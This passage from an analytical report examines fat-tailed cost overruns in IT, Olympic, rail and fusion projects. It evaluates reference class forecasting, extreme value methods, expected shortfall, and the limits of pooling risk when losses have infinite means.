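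The original Olympic sample has an average overrun of 172 percent, so m is 1.72 and the exponent is about 1.6, which is within the fitted range. But any Pareto distribution that starts at a ratio of 1.0 and has this average has the same exponent, so the match is not evidence of escalation. For IT projects, the average ratio of 1.8 gives an exponent of 2.25 and a finite variance. The simple version of the model therefore cannot explain the fatter tail above a ratio of 2.0.

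Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties in a note, writing that there is no fully reliable way to establish what generates a power law, and that attempts are likely to contain "elements of arbitrariness and speculation".

### Optimism and deliberate underestimation

The best-known explanations attribute overruns to the estimate rather than the work. The planning fallacy is the tendency to base a forecast on the details of one's own plan and neglect how similar projects turned out. Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately giving a low estimate to get a project approved. According to Budzier and Flyvbjerg, earlier research on construction suggests that deception gradually replaces honest optimism as political and organizational pressure grows.

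Like a change of baseline, a bias that affects all estimates equally shifts the whole distribution but leaves the tail exponent unchanged. The table compares the effects on the fitted IT curve of lowering every estimate by 30 percent and of fattening the tail above a ratio of 2.0.

| | Fitted IT curve | All estimates 30% lower | Tail exponent of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost ratio | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
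| Chance of exceeding 10 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 470 |

Both changes have the same effect on the chance of a tenfold cost, but only the bias raises the median, and the fatter tail has a larger effect on the chance of even higher costs. The median can therefore help separate the two explanations. The Olympics and nuclear power plants almost always go over budget, which suggests that their estimates are systematically too low. IT has the fattest fitted tail, but the median IT project finished on budget, so a bias common to all IT estimates is unlikely to be the main problem.

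Bias could fatten the tail if it varied greatly between projects. For bias alone to produce a ratio of 10, the estimate would have to be a tenth of a realistic one. This may happen with small jobs that nobody checks, but it seems less likely for a large project that several people must approve. If political pressure were the main cause of the IT tail, we might expect government projects to have a fatter tail, but the 2022 study found no significant difference between its government and company samples.

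In their sample of 1,471 IT projects, Budzier and Flyvbjerg attribute the 17 percent that overran by more than 48 percent to a loss of control, and the 6 percent that finished more than 30 percent under budget to political budget cuts. The remaining 77 percent overran by 3.6 percent on average. But they infer the budget cuts only from the shape of the distribution. Some of the projects that finished under budget may have had generous estimates or delivered less than planned.

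Low estimates can also make the work go worse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which the contingency runs out, managers turn to raising money and answering critics, and the project suffers further. London's bid for the 2012 Games included a contingency of 4.3 percent, but the eventual overrun was 76 percent. For Beijing 2022, the figures were 9.1 and 149 percent. The vicious circle could turn a moderate underestimate into an extreme overrun, but nobody has measured how much of the later cost came from diverting managers' attention.

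Evidence on the biases themselves is limited. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) correlated planners' tendency to see their projects as one of a kind with forecasting accuracy and performance in real investment decisions. Such a correlation could arise without any bias, because projects that really are unusual are also harder to forecast. In software, Jørgensen's review of 15 studies found no conclusive evidence that formal models forecast better than experts. If experts' optimism were the main source of error, we might expect the models to have a clear advantage.

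### The usual explanations of IT risk

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* considers four common explanations for why IT is so risky: the technology is immature, software is intangible and so hard to inspect, the goals are often ambiguous, and the people affected may resist the change. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and their coauthors conclude that their data neither prove nor falsify any of them.

Two more proposed explanations are bespoke design and hasty decisions, and the recommended remedies are modular design and slower planning. These explanations have much the same weakness as the other four. IT differs from roads or dams in many ways, so a comparison between project types cannot show which difference explains the extreme overruns.

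A better test would compare groups of IT projects, such as those with many links between components and those with few. If the two groups had tail exponents of 1.2 and 1.6, researchers would need about 100 projects in each tail for the difference to equal two standard errors. About 11 percent of IT projects exceed a cost ratio of 2.0, so each group would need roughly 950 projects, with records of how their components were connected.

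## Forecasts and budgets that do not rely on the variance

Planners have to set budgets before anyone knows why some projects overrun so badly. They can base these budgets on counts and percentiles of past cost ratios, which don't depend on knowing the cause or on a variance. These measures are reliable within the range of the data but give little information about costs beyond it.

### Counts and percentiles

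The share of projects that exceed a threshold has an ordinary sampling error, however fat the tail is. For a share p of n independent projects, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 20 of 100 comparable projects cost more than one and a half times their estimates, the share is 20% and the standard error is 4 percentage points.

Rare events are harder to measure. If one project in a sample of 100 exceeds a ratio of 10, the standard error is 1 percentage point, as large as the estimate. Measuring a true rate of 1 percent to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 projects.

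Percentiles within the range of the data are also usable, because they depend on how the projects rank by cost ratio. With 100 projects, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the P80 runs from the 72nd lowest ratio to the 88th. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.5, those ratios would typically be about 2.3 and 3.9, and the true P80 is 2.9. The interval for the P95 runs from the 91st lowest ratio to the 99th, which would typically be about 5 and 14, and the true P95 is 7.4. An agency with 100 projects can therefore set a reasonable P80 budget, but its P95 estimate would be very uncertain.

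### What a percentile budget leaves out

Even an exact percentile shows only how often costs will exceed the budget. The table compares two Pareto distributions of cost ratios, both with a minimum of 1, and a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the Pareto distribution with α = 3.

| | Normal | Pareto, α = 3 | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P80 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
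| P95 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| P99 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 22 |
| Average cost when the P95 is exceeded | 3.3 | 4.1 | 22 |
| Share of expected cost beyond a P95 budget | 1% | 5% | 25% |

When α falls from 3 to 1.5, the P80 less than doubles, but the average cost of a project that exceeds its P95 budget rises from 4.1 to 22 times the estimate. For a Pareto distribution, this average is α/(α − 1) times the budget. If α = 1.5, an owner who sets aside 7.4 times the estimate will stay within budget 19 times out of 20, but a project that exceeds this budget will need, on average, almost 15 times the estimate on top of it.

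Two kinds of project can also have the same P95 but very different average costs above it. If both have a P95 of 7.4 times the estimate, projects that exceed it cost on average 11 times the estimate at α = 3 and 22 times at α = 1.5. Budgeting at the P99 makes breaches rarer, but they can still be very large. If costs follow a Pareto distribution whose minimum is the estimate, projects that exceed the P99 cost on average 7 times the estimate at α = 3 and 65 times at α = 1.5.

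Olympic bids have budgeted for far less than even a modest percentile of overruns. London included a 4.3 percent contingency for 2012 and overran by 76 percent, while Beijing included 9.1 percent for 2022. Either contingency would have covered the overrun at only two of the 23 Games with known overruns, Beijing 2008 and PyeongChang 2018, so both were roughly P9 budgets. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the International Olympic Committee nevertheless described Beijing's as in line with the risk at earlier Games.

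A P50 contingency based on those 23 Games would be 118 percent, the median overrun. For a P80, the lognormal curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to the Games up to 2016 gives 266 percent, and their simple Pareto curve gives 289 percent. The two curves fit the data about equally well, so their near agreement is reassuring. At the P95, the lognormal curve gives 462 percent and the Pareto curve gives 1,135 percent, and 23 Games are far too few to show which is closer.

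### Reference class forecasting

A percentile budget needs a set of comparable projects, and reference class forecasting is the best-known procedure for choosing and using one. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in 1979 traced the planning fallacy to an "inside view", which concentrates on the plan itself (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025, *Reference class forecasting*). As a remedy, they proposed an "outside view", based on the record of similar efforts.

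Kahneman later described misjudging a project of his own. He and some colleagues estimated that a textbook would take them about two years to write, with individual guesses between one and a half and two and a half. One of them had seen many such projects. When Kahneman asked how long they usually took, this colleague could not recall any that had taken less than seven years, and said about 40 percent were never finished. The group carried on anyway, and the book took eight years.

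*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) turns the outside view into five steps for such projects.

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project.
2. Collect their outcomes and arrange them as a distribution, including the extremes.
3. Guess where the new project will fall in that distribution.
4. Estimate how well such guesses have predicted outcomes, as a correlation between 0 and 1.
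5. Move the guess toward the average of the class, and move it further if the correlation is low.

For example, if the class has an average cost ratio of 1.4, the planners expect 1.1 and the correlation is 0.3, the corrected forecast is 1.4 + 0.3 × (1.1 − 1.4), or 1.31.

The last two steps are unreliable for fat-tailed costs because they use an average and a correlation, which are both unstable when the variance is infinite. A planner could make the same correction to the logarithms of the cost ratios, which have thinner tails. The simpler version in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) avoids the problem. The planner chooses the class, establishes its distribution and compares the new project with it, usually by taking the uplift from a percentile of that distribution.

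According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), a rail investor who accepts a 50 percent risk of an overrun should add 40 percent to the usual kind of estimate, or £1.6 billion for a project estimated at £4 billion. Reducing the risk to 10 percent requires adding £2.7 billion instead. These uplifts require neither a variance nor an assumption about the shape of the tail.

Planners may still adjust the uplift if they think their project is more or less risky than the class. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric project, warns that such adjustments need hard evidence, because without it they reintroduce optimism.

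The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. Britain was the first European country to require it for government transport projects, and Denmark soon followed. Cantarelli and colleagues list seven other countries that have used it on individual projects, including Australia, Germany and South Africa.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference class forecasting and found generally favorable but mixed results. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method improved on the original estimates and did best before the design was complete, after which regression models did better. In a study of 23 construction projects, it beat Monte Carlo simulation, but a related study found that this held only if the reference projects were similar enough to the new one. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no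 strong reason to adopt the method, perhaps because the existing estimates were already fairly accurate.

Some of this evidence is weak. One study that supports reference class forecasting over Monte Carlo simulation compared British projects that used reference class forecasting with American projects that used Monte Carlo, so differences between the countries could explain the result.

Better cost forecasts also don't guarantee better decisions. Researchers who studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that reference class forecasting would have stopped some that lost money, but also some that were worthwhile. They concluded that it would not have improved the economic performance of the whole group.

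Individual cases attract more attention but are less informative. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) presented the first practical use of reference class forecasting, on transport projects. *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to Fusion power plant cost estimates* (Brown, Lux and Cowan) describes that first case, a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including £64 million for contingency. In 2004 reviewers used the method to calculate a P50 of £357 million and a P80 of £400 million. They warned that even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at a later stage of planning. The line opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices.

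The reference class forecast was closer than the promoters' estimate, but the final cost was still 57 percent above the P80.

High Speed Two (HS2), a railway under construction between London and Birmingham, is a larger example. In 2020 the government used the outcomes of 526 past projects to set the project's budget. It started from a point estimate of £34.7 billion. Adding 18 percent to the remaining costs gave a P50 target of £40 billion, and adding 37 percent gave a P75 limit of £45 billion. Alexander (2026), in *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, put the expected cost at £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion in 2019 prices, 58 to 83 percent above the P75 limit.

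The choice of reference class probably explains little of this gap. In the 2026 Oxford data, 27 percent of rail projects had cost ratios above 1.5, so a P75 uplift based on them would be slightly over 50 percent. Applying that uplift to the costs still to come would have raised the limit only to about £49 billion.

The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to changes in scope, underestimation and inefficient delivery. Past projects had the same problems, and their outcomes should already reflect them, so these causes do not excuse the forecast. The audit office also considers the new estimate highly uncertain.

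One project in four should exceed its P75, so a breach does not show that the forecast was wrong. But Parliament could not tell from the £45 billion limit how far above it the cost might go.

The planners of Crossrail, a railway across London, rejected standard uplifts in favor of their own risk analysis, and the cost rose 28 percent, from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion. Brown and colleagues suggest that this choice may have contributed to the overrun. However, HS2 did use a reference class and is now expected to have a far larger overrun, and two projects are too few to show which method is better.

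A proper test of P80 budgets would check many at once. Of 50 independent projects, about ten should go over budget, give or take three. Many of the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues review instead compare a single forecast with the final cost. This tests the middle of the distribution rather than the upper end, which is the main concern with fat tails.

### Projects that seem unique

The method cannot help planners who refuse to compare their project with others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the tendency to see one's own project as one of a kind "uniqueness bias". In their example, a manager in the Czech Republic rated a standard warehouse software installation as completely unique because nobody had used the product in that country before, even though the same company was already running it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

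Researchers asked managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate how unique their project was, from one to ten. Cost data were available for 167 of the projects. Each additional point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. On the fitted line, projects rated one finished about 6 percent under budget on average, and those rated ten finished 38 percent over.

The difference was larger for extreme overruns, defined as 76 percent or more. The estimated risk was 1 percent for projects rated one and 37 percent for those rated ten, although the published coefficients imply about 30 percent for the latter. Perceived uniqueness had no significant relationship with delays.

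This does not establish that the bias caused the overruns. The managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, so a manager whose costs had tripled may have called the project unique to explain the overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out statistically, but they still think the evidence strongly favors bias as the cause, which seems too confident. Projects with high ratings also tended to have more unknowns and shifting requirements. These features did not significantly improve predictions of extreme overruns, but with only about 27 such overruns in the sample, the test could easily have missed an effect.

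They also found an earlier or simultaneous project with a similar scope for each of the 59 projects rated seven or higher. Comparison was therefore possible, but these 59 may still have been less predictable than other projects in their class.

Planners can act on the finding without knowing its cause. If a team calls its project unique before work begins, that is a reason to look for past projects that also seemed unusual, and possibly to use a higher uplift, rather than to do without a reference class.

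A Swedish official found a sensible way to estimate the cost risk of decommissioning nuclear power plants when almost no country had completed a planned decommissioning. Consultants had estimated a lower cost risk for this work than researchers had measured for ordinary roads and railways. He thought this made no sense, because the work would take decades and nobody had much experience of it. He used the road and railway overruns as a minimum, to be revised as evidence came in, and this became national policy.

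Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) note in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* that there are no completed fusion plants to compare with. British planners therefore use nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport as comparisons, and add uplifts to reach a P50, P70 or P80. Woodruff and colleagues call this the only pragmatic approach at present, but question whether risks carry over from one field to another.

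For STEP, a British government program to build a prototype fusion plant, consultants assembled a class of more than 250 projects worth over $600 billion. The resulting uplift is confidential. Brown and colleagues checked it against a few public cases and got an uplift of 118 percent. That figure may be the ratio of final cost to estimate rather than the increase, because the same paper makes that mistake with Crossrail, giving its increase as 128 percent when that was the ratio.

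Brown and colleagues cite guidance that a reference class should contain at least 20 to 30 projects. With 25 projects, a 95 percent confidence interval for the P80 runs from the 16th lowest cost to the 24th lowest, so a class of the minimum size gives only a rough budget. The fusion class is large enough to avoid this problem, but its size does not make railway costs more relevant to reactors.

The costing standard itself models uncertainty differently. It multiplies the base cost by three random factors, for material prices, technical maturity and the rate of learning:

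C = C<sub>0</sub> × U<sub>mat</sub> × U<sub>TRL</sub> × U<sub>LR</sub>

The factors are typically lognormal. If all three are lognormal and independent, their product is also lognormal, and its σ is the square root of the sum of their squared σ's. With σ's of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the combined σ is 0.54, the P80 is 1.6 times the median cost, and the chance of exceeding ten times the median is about one in 100,000. The variance is finite because the analyst chose lognormal factors, not because records of past projects show it. It is therefore useful to check such a model, especially its upper percentiles, against a reference class.

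### Extreme value methods

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest outcomes, including those larger than any in the data. Taleb and colleagues point out that the Netherlands designs its dams and dykes for such modeled extremes rather than for the average sea level.

The most suitable version for projects is called peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a high threshold u, keeps only the projects above it and records the excess y, the amount by which each cost ratio exceeds u. For almost all common distributions, these excesses come closer to one family of curves as u rises. It is the generalized Pareto distribution:

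P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

Here β sets the width and ξ (xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e<sup>−y/β</sup>, which falls much faster. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than β/|ξ|. The analyst therefore does not have to assume a power law at the start. A lognormal tail has ξ = 0 in the limit, but it approaches that limit so slowly that a fit to real data may still give a positive value.

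The mean is finite if ξ is below 1, and the variance is finite if ξ is below 0.5. The first condition also decides whether expected shortfall exists. Expected shortfall is the average cost of the projects that exceed a given percentile, such as the 4.1 and 22 in the earlier table. It needs a finite mean but not a finite variance, so an owner can use it at α = 1.5. If x<sub>p</sub> is the percentile, the expected shortfall is

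(x<sub>p</sub> + β − ξu)/(1 − ξ)

For example, suppose 20 of an agency's 200 projects have cost ratios above 2.0, and the fitted values are ξ = 0.6 and β = 1.2. The chance that a project exceeds a ratio x is then 0.1 × (1 + 0.5(x − 2))<sup>−1.67</sup>. Setting this to 1 percent gives a P99 of about 8. The expected shortfall at the P99 is 8/0.4, or 20 times the estimate. If ξ were 1 or more, the expected shortfall would be infinite, but the agency could still report the median cost of projects that exceed the P99.

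The method estimates ξ very imprecisely when few projects lie above the threshold. With k projects above it, the standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k. The table applies this formula to an estimate of ξ = 0.6 (α = 1.67).

| Projects above the threshold | 95% interval for ξ | Equivalent range for α |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.10 to 1.30 | from an infinite mean to a tail with a maximum |
| 100 | 0.29 to 0.91 | 1.1 to 3.5 |
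| 500 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 1.5 to 1.9 |

An agency with 20 projects above the threshold can rule out almost nothing. With 100, the average cost of a breach far into the tail could still be anywhere from 1.4 to almost 12 times the budget. Even with 500, the agency could not rule out a finite variance. If one project in ten exceeds the threshold, it would need records of 5,000 projects to have 500 such cases.

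Fitting a simple Pareto distribution gives a standard error of ξ/√k, which is 2.7 times smaller in this example. The estimate is more precise because the method assumes that the tail is an exact power law from the threshold upward. If the 495 IT projects with ratios above 2.0 gave the same exponent of 1.3 under the more flexible method, the 95 percent interval would run from about 1.1 to 1.6. That would still be evidence for infinite variance, provided 2.0 is a suitable threshold.

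Given this uncertainty, some planners may do better to leave a wide margin than to calculate a precise extreme. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite Harold Edwin Hurst, who studied the Nile's water levels and had the Aswan High Dam built much higher than conventional forecasts required. He did not try to predict the exact maximum. A wide margin works less well in a budget than in a dam, since a project team may spend the extra money simply because it is there.

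### The objection that the past misleads

Reference class forecasting relies on historical data, which fat tails can make misleading. This is a good reason not to use the average of the class as an uplift, or to trust a P99 from a few dozen projects. It is a much weaker objection to using a P50 or P80, because those percentiles do not depend on how extreme the worst projects are.

The objection is stronger if conditions have changed. Flyvbjerg and other researchers faced this problem in Hong Kong, where cost estimates became more accurate after the government introduced a new kind of risk analysis in 1993. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) therefore leaves out projects that started before then.

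Dropping old projects can reduce precision only slightly. Suppose an agency has 100 projects, half from before a reform and half from after it. If 30 percent of the old ones and 10 percent of the new ones overran badly, the combined share is 20 percent, with a standard error of 4 points, but that share describes neither group. The new projects alone give 10 percent, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The tail exponent is harder to estimate from the new projects alone, because they include only five bad overruns.

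These forecasts can also change the estimating behavior that produced the data. Cantarelli and colleagues report a concern that sponsors will submit lower estimates because they know an uplift will be added, which would make the old uplift too small. If estimators instead add more contingency of their own, planners will count some risks twice and the budget will be too large. An agency can guard against both problems by regularly comparing recent estimates with final costs and recalculating the uplifts.

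Another criticism in the review, that past data can measure known risks but not true uncertainty, is partly right. The final costs of past projects include the effects of many surprises that nobody had listed in advance, so a reference class covers surprises of the kind and frequency that occurred before, but not new kinds or ones so rare that none occurred in any project in the class.

### The chance of a breach and the size of the loss

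Taleb objects to threshold forecasts for a different reason, which he, Bar-Yam and Cirillo gave in a 2020 exchange with the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his colleagues about forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Many early forecasts had failed. Taleb and his colleagues thought both the forecasters and their critics were mistaken, because a single number describes a fat-tailed variable poorly even if it turns out to be right.

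They also call the chance of exceeding a threshold "essentially useless for risk management purposes", because a small error in a probability can mean a large error in the loss. Taleb (2020) points out that finance and insurance rely on expected shortfall instead.

Taleb and colleagues are right that one threshold is not enough, as the P95 example shows. "Useless" goes too far, though, because the expected cost beyond a budget b is the sum of the chances of exceeding every higher threshold:

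expected cost beyond b = ∫<sub>b</sub><sup>∞</sup> P(X > x) dx

A planner who knew all these probabilities could calculate the expected loss exactly, but nobody can measure the probabilities of costs far beyond the data. With a P95 budget and α = 3, thresholds above ten times the budget contribute only 1 percent of this integral, so planners can estimate nearly all of the expected loss from thresholds they can observe. At α = 1.5, those higher thresholds contribute 32 percent, although only about one project in 630 costs more than ten times its budget.

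In some decisions, the chance of crossing a threshold matters most. If a company would go bankrupt at three times the estimated cost, its owners need to know how likely that is, because ten times the estimate would hardly be worse for them. A government that has promised to finish a railway has no such limit, so it also needs to know how large the loss could be.

Taleb and colleagues prefer to estimate the tail exponent and argue that estimates of it converge quickly. But their criticism of probabilities applies to the exponent too, because a small error in an exponent near 1 changes the expected shortfall as drastically as it changes the mean.

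A planner can therefore report the chance of a breach and a range for its cost. Under the fitted IT curve, a project has a 5 percent chance of costing more than 3.6 times its estimate. If it does, the median cost is about 6 times the estimate. The average is much less certain. The fitted exponent is 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across the 2022 study's resamples, which account for uncertainty about where the tail begins. The average cost of such a project would be 11 times the estimate if the exponent were 1.5 and 39 times if it were 1.1.

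## Pooling risk across many projects

An agency that cannot predict what one project will cost may still be able to predict the total cost of fifty. Many organizations therefore give each project a modest budget and keep a central reserve for those that exceed it. How much this saves depends on how quickly overruns average out as the number of projects grows.

### The case for a central reserve

*The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk* (Smart 2012) gives an example of ten projects with independent, normally distributed costs. Their ten P80 budgets would add up to 25 percent more than the expected total cost. But low costs on some projects usually offset high costs on others, so a P80 budget for all ten together needs to be only 8 percent above the expected total, which an agency could reach by funding each project at its P61. Funding each at its P80 would give the portfolio more than 99 percent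 confidence and tie up money that could pay for other projects. GAO's *Cost Contingency* warns of the same effect.

Some evidence suggests that central reserves work in practice. The National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017) reports that budgeting projects at the P70 and holding reserves at a higher level improved a portfolio's cost performance and reduced breaches of the Nunn-McCurdy Amendment, a US law on cost growth in defense programs. However, larger project budgets would reduce breaches even without a central reserve.

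The saving also depends on getting unspent money back. Smart (2012), in *Here, There Be Dragons*, examined 112 NASA missions with an average cost growth of 53 percent and a median of 32 percent. A lognormal distribution with a standard deviation equal to its mean fitted the data well. Under this distribution, a mission that exceeds a P70 budget needs on average another 89 percent of that budget. Since 30 percent of missions do so, Smart expects overruns to average 27 percent of the combined budgets. The distribution also implies that the other missions leave about 35 percent of the combined budgets unspent. If the agency recovers this money, it can cover the average overruns, but if project teams spend it, the agency needs a 27 percent reserve just to cover average overruns.

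### How fat tails slow pooling down

Smart repeated the ten-project calculation with Pareto distributions. He took their tail exponent, 3.07, from cost growth on an earlier sample of NASA missions. In his simulation, each project needed funding at its 77.5th percentile of cost to give the portfolio 80 percent confidence, and he concluded that pooling had minimal benefit, if any.

This conclusion is too pessimistic. In a Pareto distribution with that exponent, the mean is at about P70, so even in an unlimited pool, each project would need roughly P70 funding to cover the average cost. Separate P80 budgets would add 14 percent to the expected total, while Smart's pooled budget adds 10 percent. Pooling therefore cuts the reserve by about a third, compared with two-thirds in the normal example.

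Pooling is much less effective when the variance is infinite. The second column of the table applies the convergence rule from the section on averages. The third column compares the chance that ten pooled projects have a very high average cost with the chance that a single project has an equally high cost.

| Tail exponent α | Independent projects needed to cut the spread of the average tenfold | Chance of an extreme cost, pool of ten relative to one project |
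|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 1.3 | about 21,500 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 100 billion | 0.79 |
| 1 | no number is enough | 1 |
| 0.8 | no number is enough | 1.6 |

An extreme total usually comes from one project, which explains the third column. To raise the average of ten projects by a given large amount, one project must overrun by ten times that amount. This is 10<sup>α</sup> times less likely for each project, but there are ten of them, so the average is 10<sup>1−α</sup> times as likely as a single project to overrun by the given amount. Pooling reduces extreme risk if α is above 1 and increases it if α is below 1.

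At the IT exponent of 1.3, pooling still helps, but the reserve has to be large. Suppose a government runs 50 independent IT projects, each estimated at £100 million, and their costs follow the curve fitted in the 2022 study. There is a 48 percent chance that at least one costs more than ten times its estimate. That project alone would overspend by at least £900 million, or 18 percent of the whole program's estimate. There is also a 5 percent chance that at least one costs more than about 71 times its estimate, which would add at least 140 percent of the program's estimate to the total cost.

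### When sharing makes every owner worse off

In 1965, Eugene Fama wrote about the case where α is at or below 1, according to *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026). Later work showed that diversification in this case increases the chance of sufficiently extreme losses. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that for Pareto losses it increases the chance of exceeding every level above the minimum loss.

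Their theorem compares one loss, X, with a weighted average of several losses, in which the weights θ<sub>i</sub> add up to one:

P(θ<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + … + θ<sub>n</sub>X<sub>n</sub> > x) > P(X > x)

The losses must all have the same Pareto distribution, with α of 1 or less and therefore an infinite mean. They must also be independent, or negatively dependent, meaning that a small loss for one owner makes small losses for the others less likely. At least two weights must be positive.

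For example, suppose two companies each face a loss of at least £1 million, with α = 1, and each would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than £10 million. Alone, each has a 10 percent chance of bankruptcy. If they agree to split both losses equally, both go bankrupt when the losses total more than £20 million. One loss above £19 million is enough, because the other is at least £1 million. The chance that at least one loss is that large is 10.2 percent. Two smaller losses can also total more than £20 million, which raises the chance of bankruptcy to 11.5 percent.

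Sharing has two opposite effects here. Each company pays only half of its own loss, but it also pays half of the other's. At α = 1, doubling the size of a loss halves its probability, so the two effects of a single large loss cancel out. The combinations of two moderately large losses then make sharing worse. For two such losses with a minimum of 1, the exact chance that their average exceeds x is

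1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x<sup>2</sup>)

The first term is the chance for a single loss, and the second is positive for every x above 1.

The next table shows how the result changes with the tail exponent.

| α | Chance of paying more than £10 million alone | Chance when two companies share equally |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 44% |

Sharing at α = 1 reduces the chance that at least one company goes bankrupt from 19 percent to 11.5 percent. But under the agreement the companies always go bankrupt together, so the expected number of bankruptcies rises from 0.20 to 0.23.

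The theorem cannot hold for losses with a finite mean unless the losses are always equal. The mean of a positive loss is the sum, over all levels, of its chance of exceeding each level. If a half share in each of two losses were more likely than one whole loss to exceed every level, it would therefore have a higher mean. But when the two losses are identically distributed, the means are the same. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, shows that when the mean is finite, the shared loss is less variable, which is the usual argument for diversification.

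For projects, this theorem matters less than how slowly pooling reduces risk when α is between 1 and 2, because the evidence that α is below 1 is weak. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) extends the theorem to losses that follow such a power law only above some level, provided that losses below that level tend to be at least as large as the same power law would make them. The result then applies only above that level. For IT costs, where exponents below 1 appear only at cost ratios above about 7, it would concern pools whose average project costs more than about seven times its estimate, an outcome few organizations plan for.

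### A market for infinite-mean losses

The 2024 paper examines what happens if owners can trade such losses. Each owner starts with one loss and can pay others to take part of it or be paid to take part of theirs. Each owner tries to minimize the sum of their risk and a cost for changing the total amount of risk they hold.

Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, meaning a set of prices and holdings that nobody wants to change, each owner holds only one loss. Owners may swap entire losses but never share them. All the losses have the same price per unit, and trading doesn't make anyone better off. By contrast, when independent losses have finite means and owners measure risk by expected shortfall, there is an equilibrium in which everyone holds a proportional share of the whole pool.

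Outsiders who have no losses of their own can change the result. If they tolerate risk better than the owners do, both sides can gain when the owners transfer some or all of their losses to them. In an equilibrium, each outsider takes a small part of a single loss. The gain comes from dividing each loss among more people with money to absorb it, rather than from combining different losses. This describes what a treasury can offer a small agency better than the usual argument about diversification does.

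The model assumes that everyone knows the distribution of the losses. In a real market, an owner probably knows more about a troubled project than an outsider does, which could make outsiders demand a higher price or refuse to take part.

### Losses with an upper limit

The theorem remains relevant to real losses, even though they have an upper limit and so a finite mean. Chen and colleagues show that if each loss is capped, sharing still makes a loss above any given level more likely, for levels up to the cap multiplied by the smallest share. With a cap of 100 times the minimum loss, this holds for two equal partners at every level up to 50 times the minimum. For ten equal partners, the guarantee extends only to 10 times the minimum, and for 100 or more it disappears. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) gives a similar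 result for comparing one diversified pool with another.

A large enough pool can therefore work well even when the uncapped losses have an infinite mean. At α = 1 with the same cap, a single owner needs 20 times the minimum loss for 95 percent confidence, while each owner in a pool of 1,000 independent losses needs only about 6.3 times. With a much higher cap, the pool would also have to be much larger to achieve a similar saving.

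Chen and colleagues also tested the idea on insurance claims for marine losses and the costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta. The estimated tail exponents were 0.92 for the marine losses and 0.85 for the wildfire costs. They rescaled the marine losses to a similar size, then combined independent draws from the two records. At most percentiles up to about the 98th, the combined loss was higher than the sum of the two separate losses at the same percentile. Above that, combining them reduced the risk, which must eventually happen because both records have a largest value.

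Cancelling a project can cap its cost, though the owner may still lose everything spent so far. Limited liability caps only what a company's shareholders lose and leaves the remaining losses to creditors, customers or the government.

### Shared causes and dominant projects

The figures so far for project pools all assume that the projects are independent. If project costs have a finite variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below √ρ times that of one project, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of any number of projects varies at least as much as the average of ten independent ones. A rise in steel prices or the failure of a shared supplier could easily produce a correlation of that size.

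Pooling can help even less when the shared cause of losses is fat-tailed. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, consider losses that are each the product of a common shock and an individual factor. They prove that pooling never reduces the risk at any percentile, whatever the individual factors, if the common shock belongs to a class of infinite-mean distributions that includes the Pareto with α of 1 or less. For projects, pooling would not reduce the risk from a sufficiently fat-tailed shared shock even if the differences between individual costs were thin-tailed. A price shock with a finite mean would not meet their condition, but pooling still could not average it away.

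The benefit of pooling also depends on the projects' relative sizes. Suppose a transport department has one £40 billion railway and 99 roads that cost £400 million each. If all 100 projects have the same percentage uncertainty and are independent, the portfolio is only about as well diversified as four projects of equal size. The railway makes up about half the budget, so savings on the roads cannot reliably cover its overrun. The department would do better to keep a separate reserve for the railway than to treat it as just one of the 100 projects.

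### Insurance, fixed-price contracts and public treasuries

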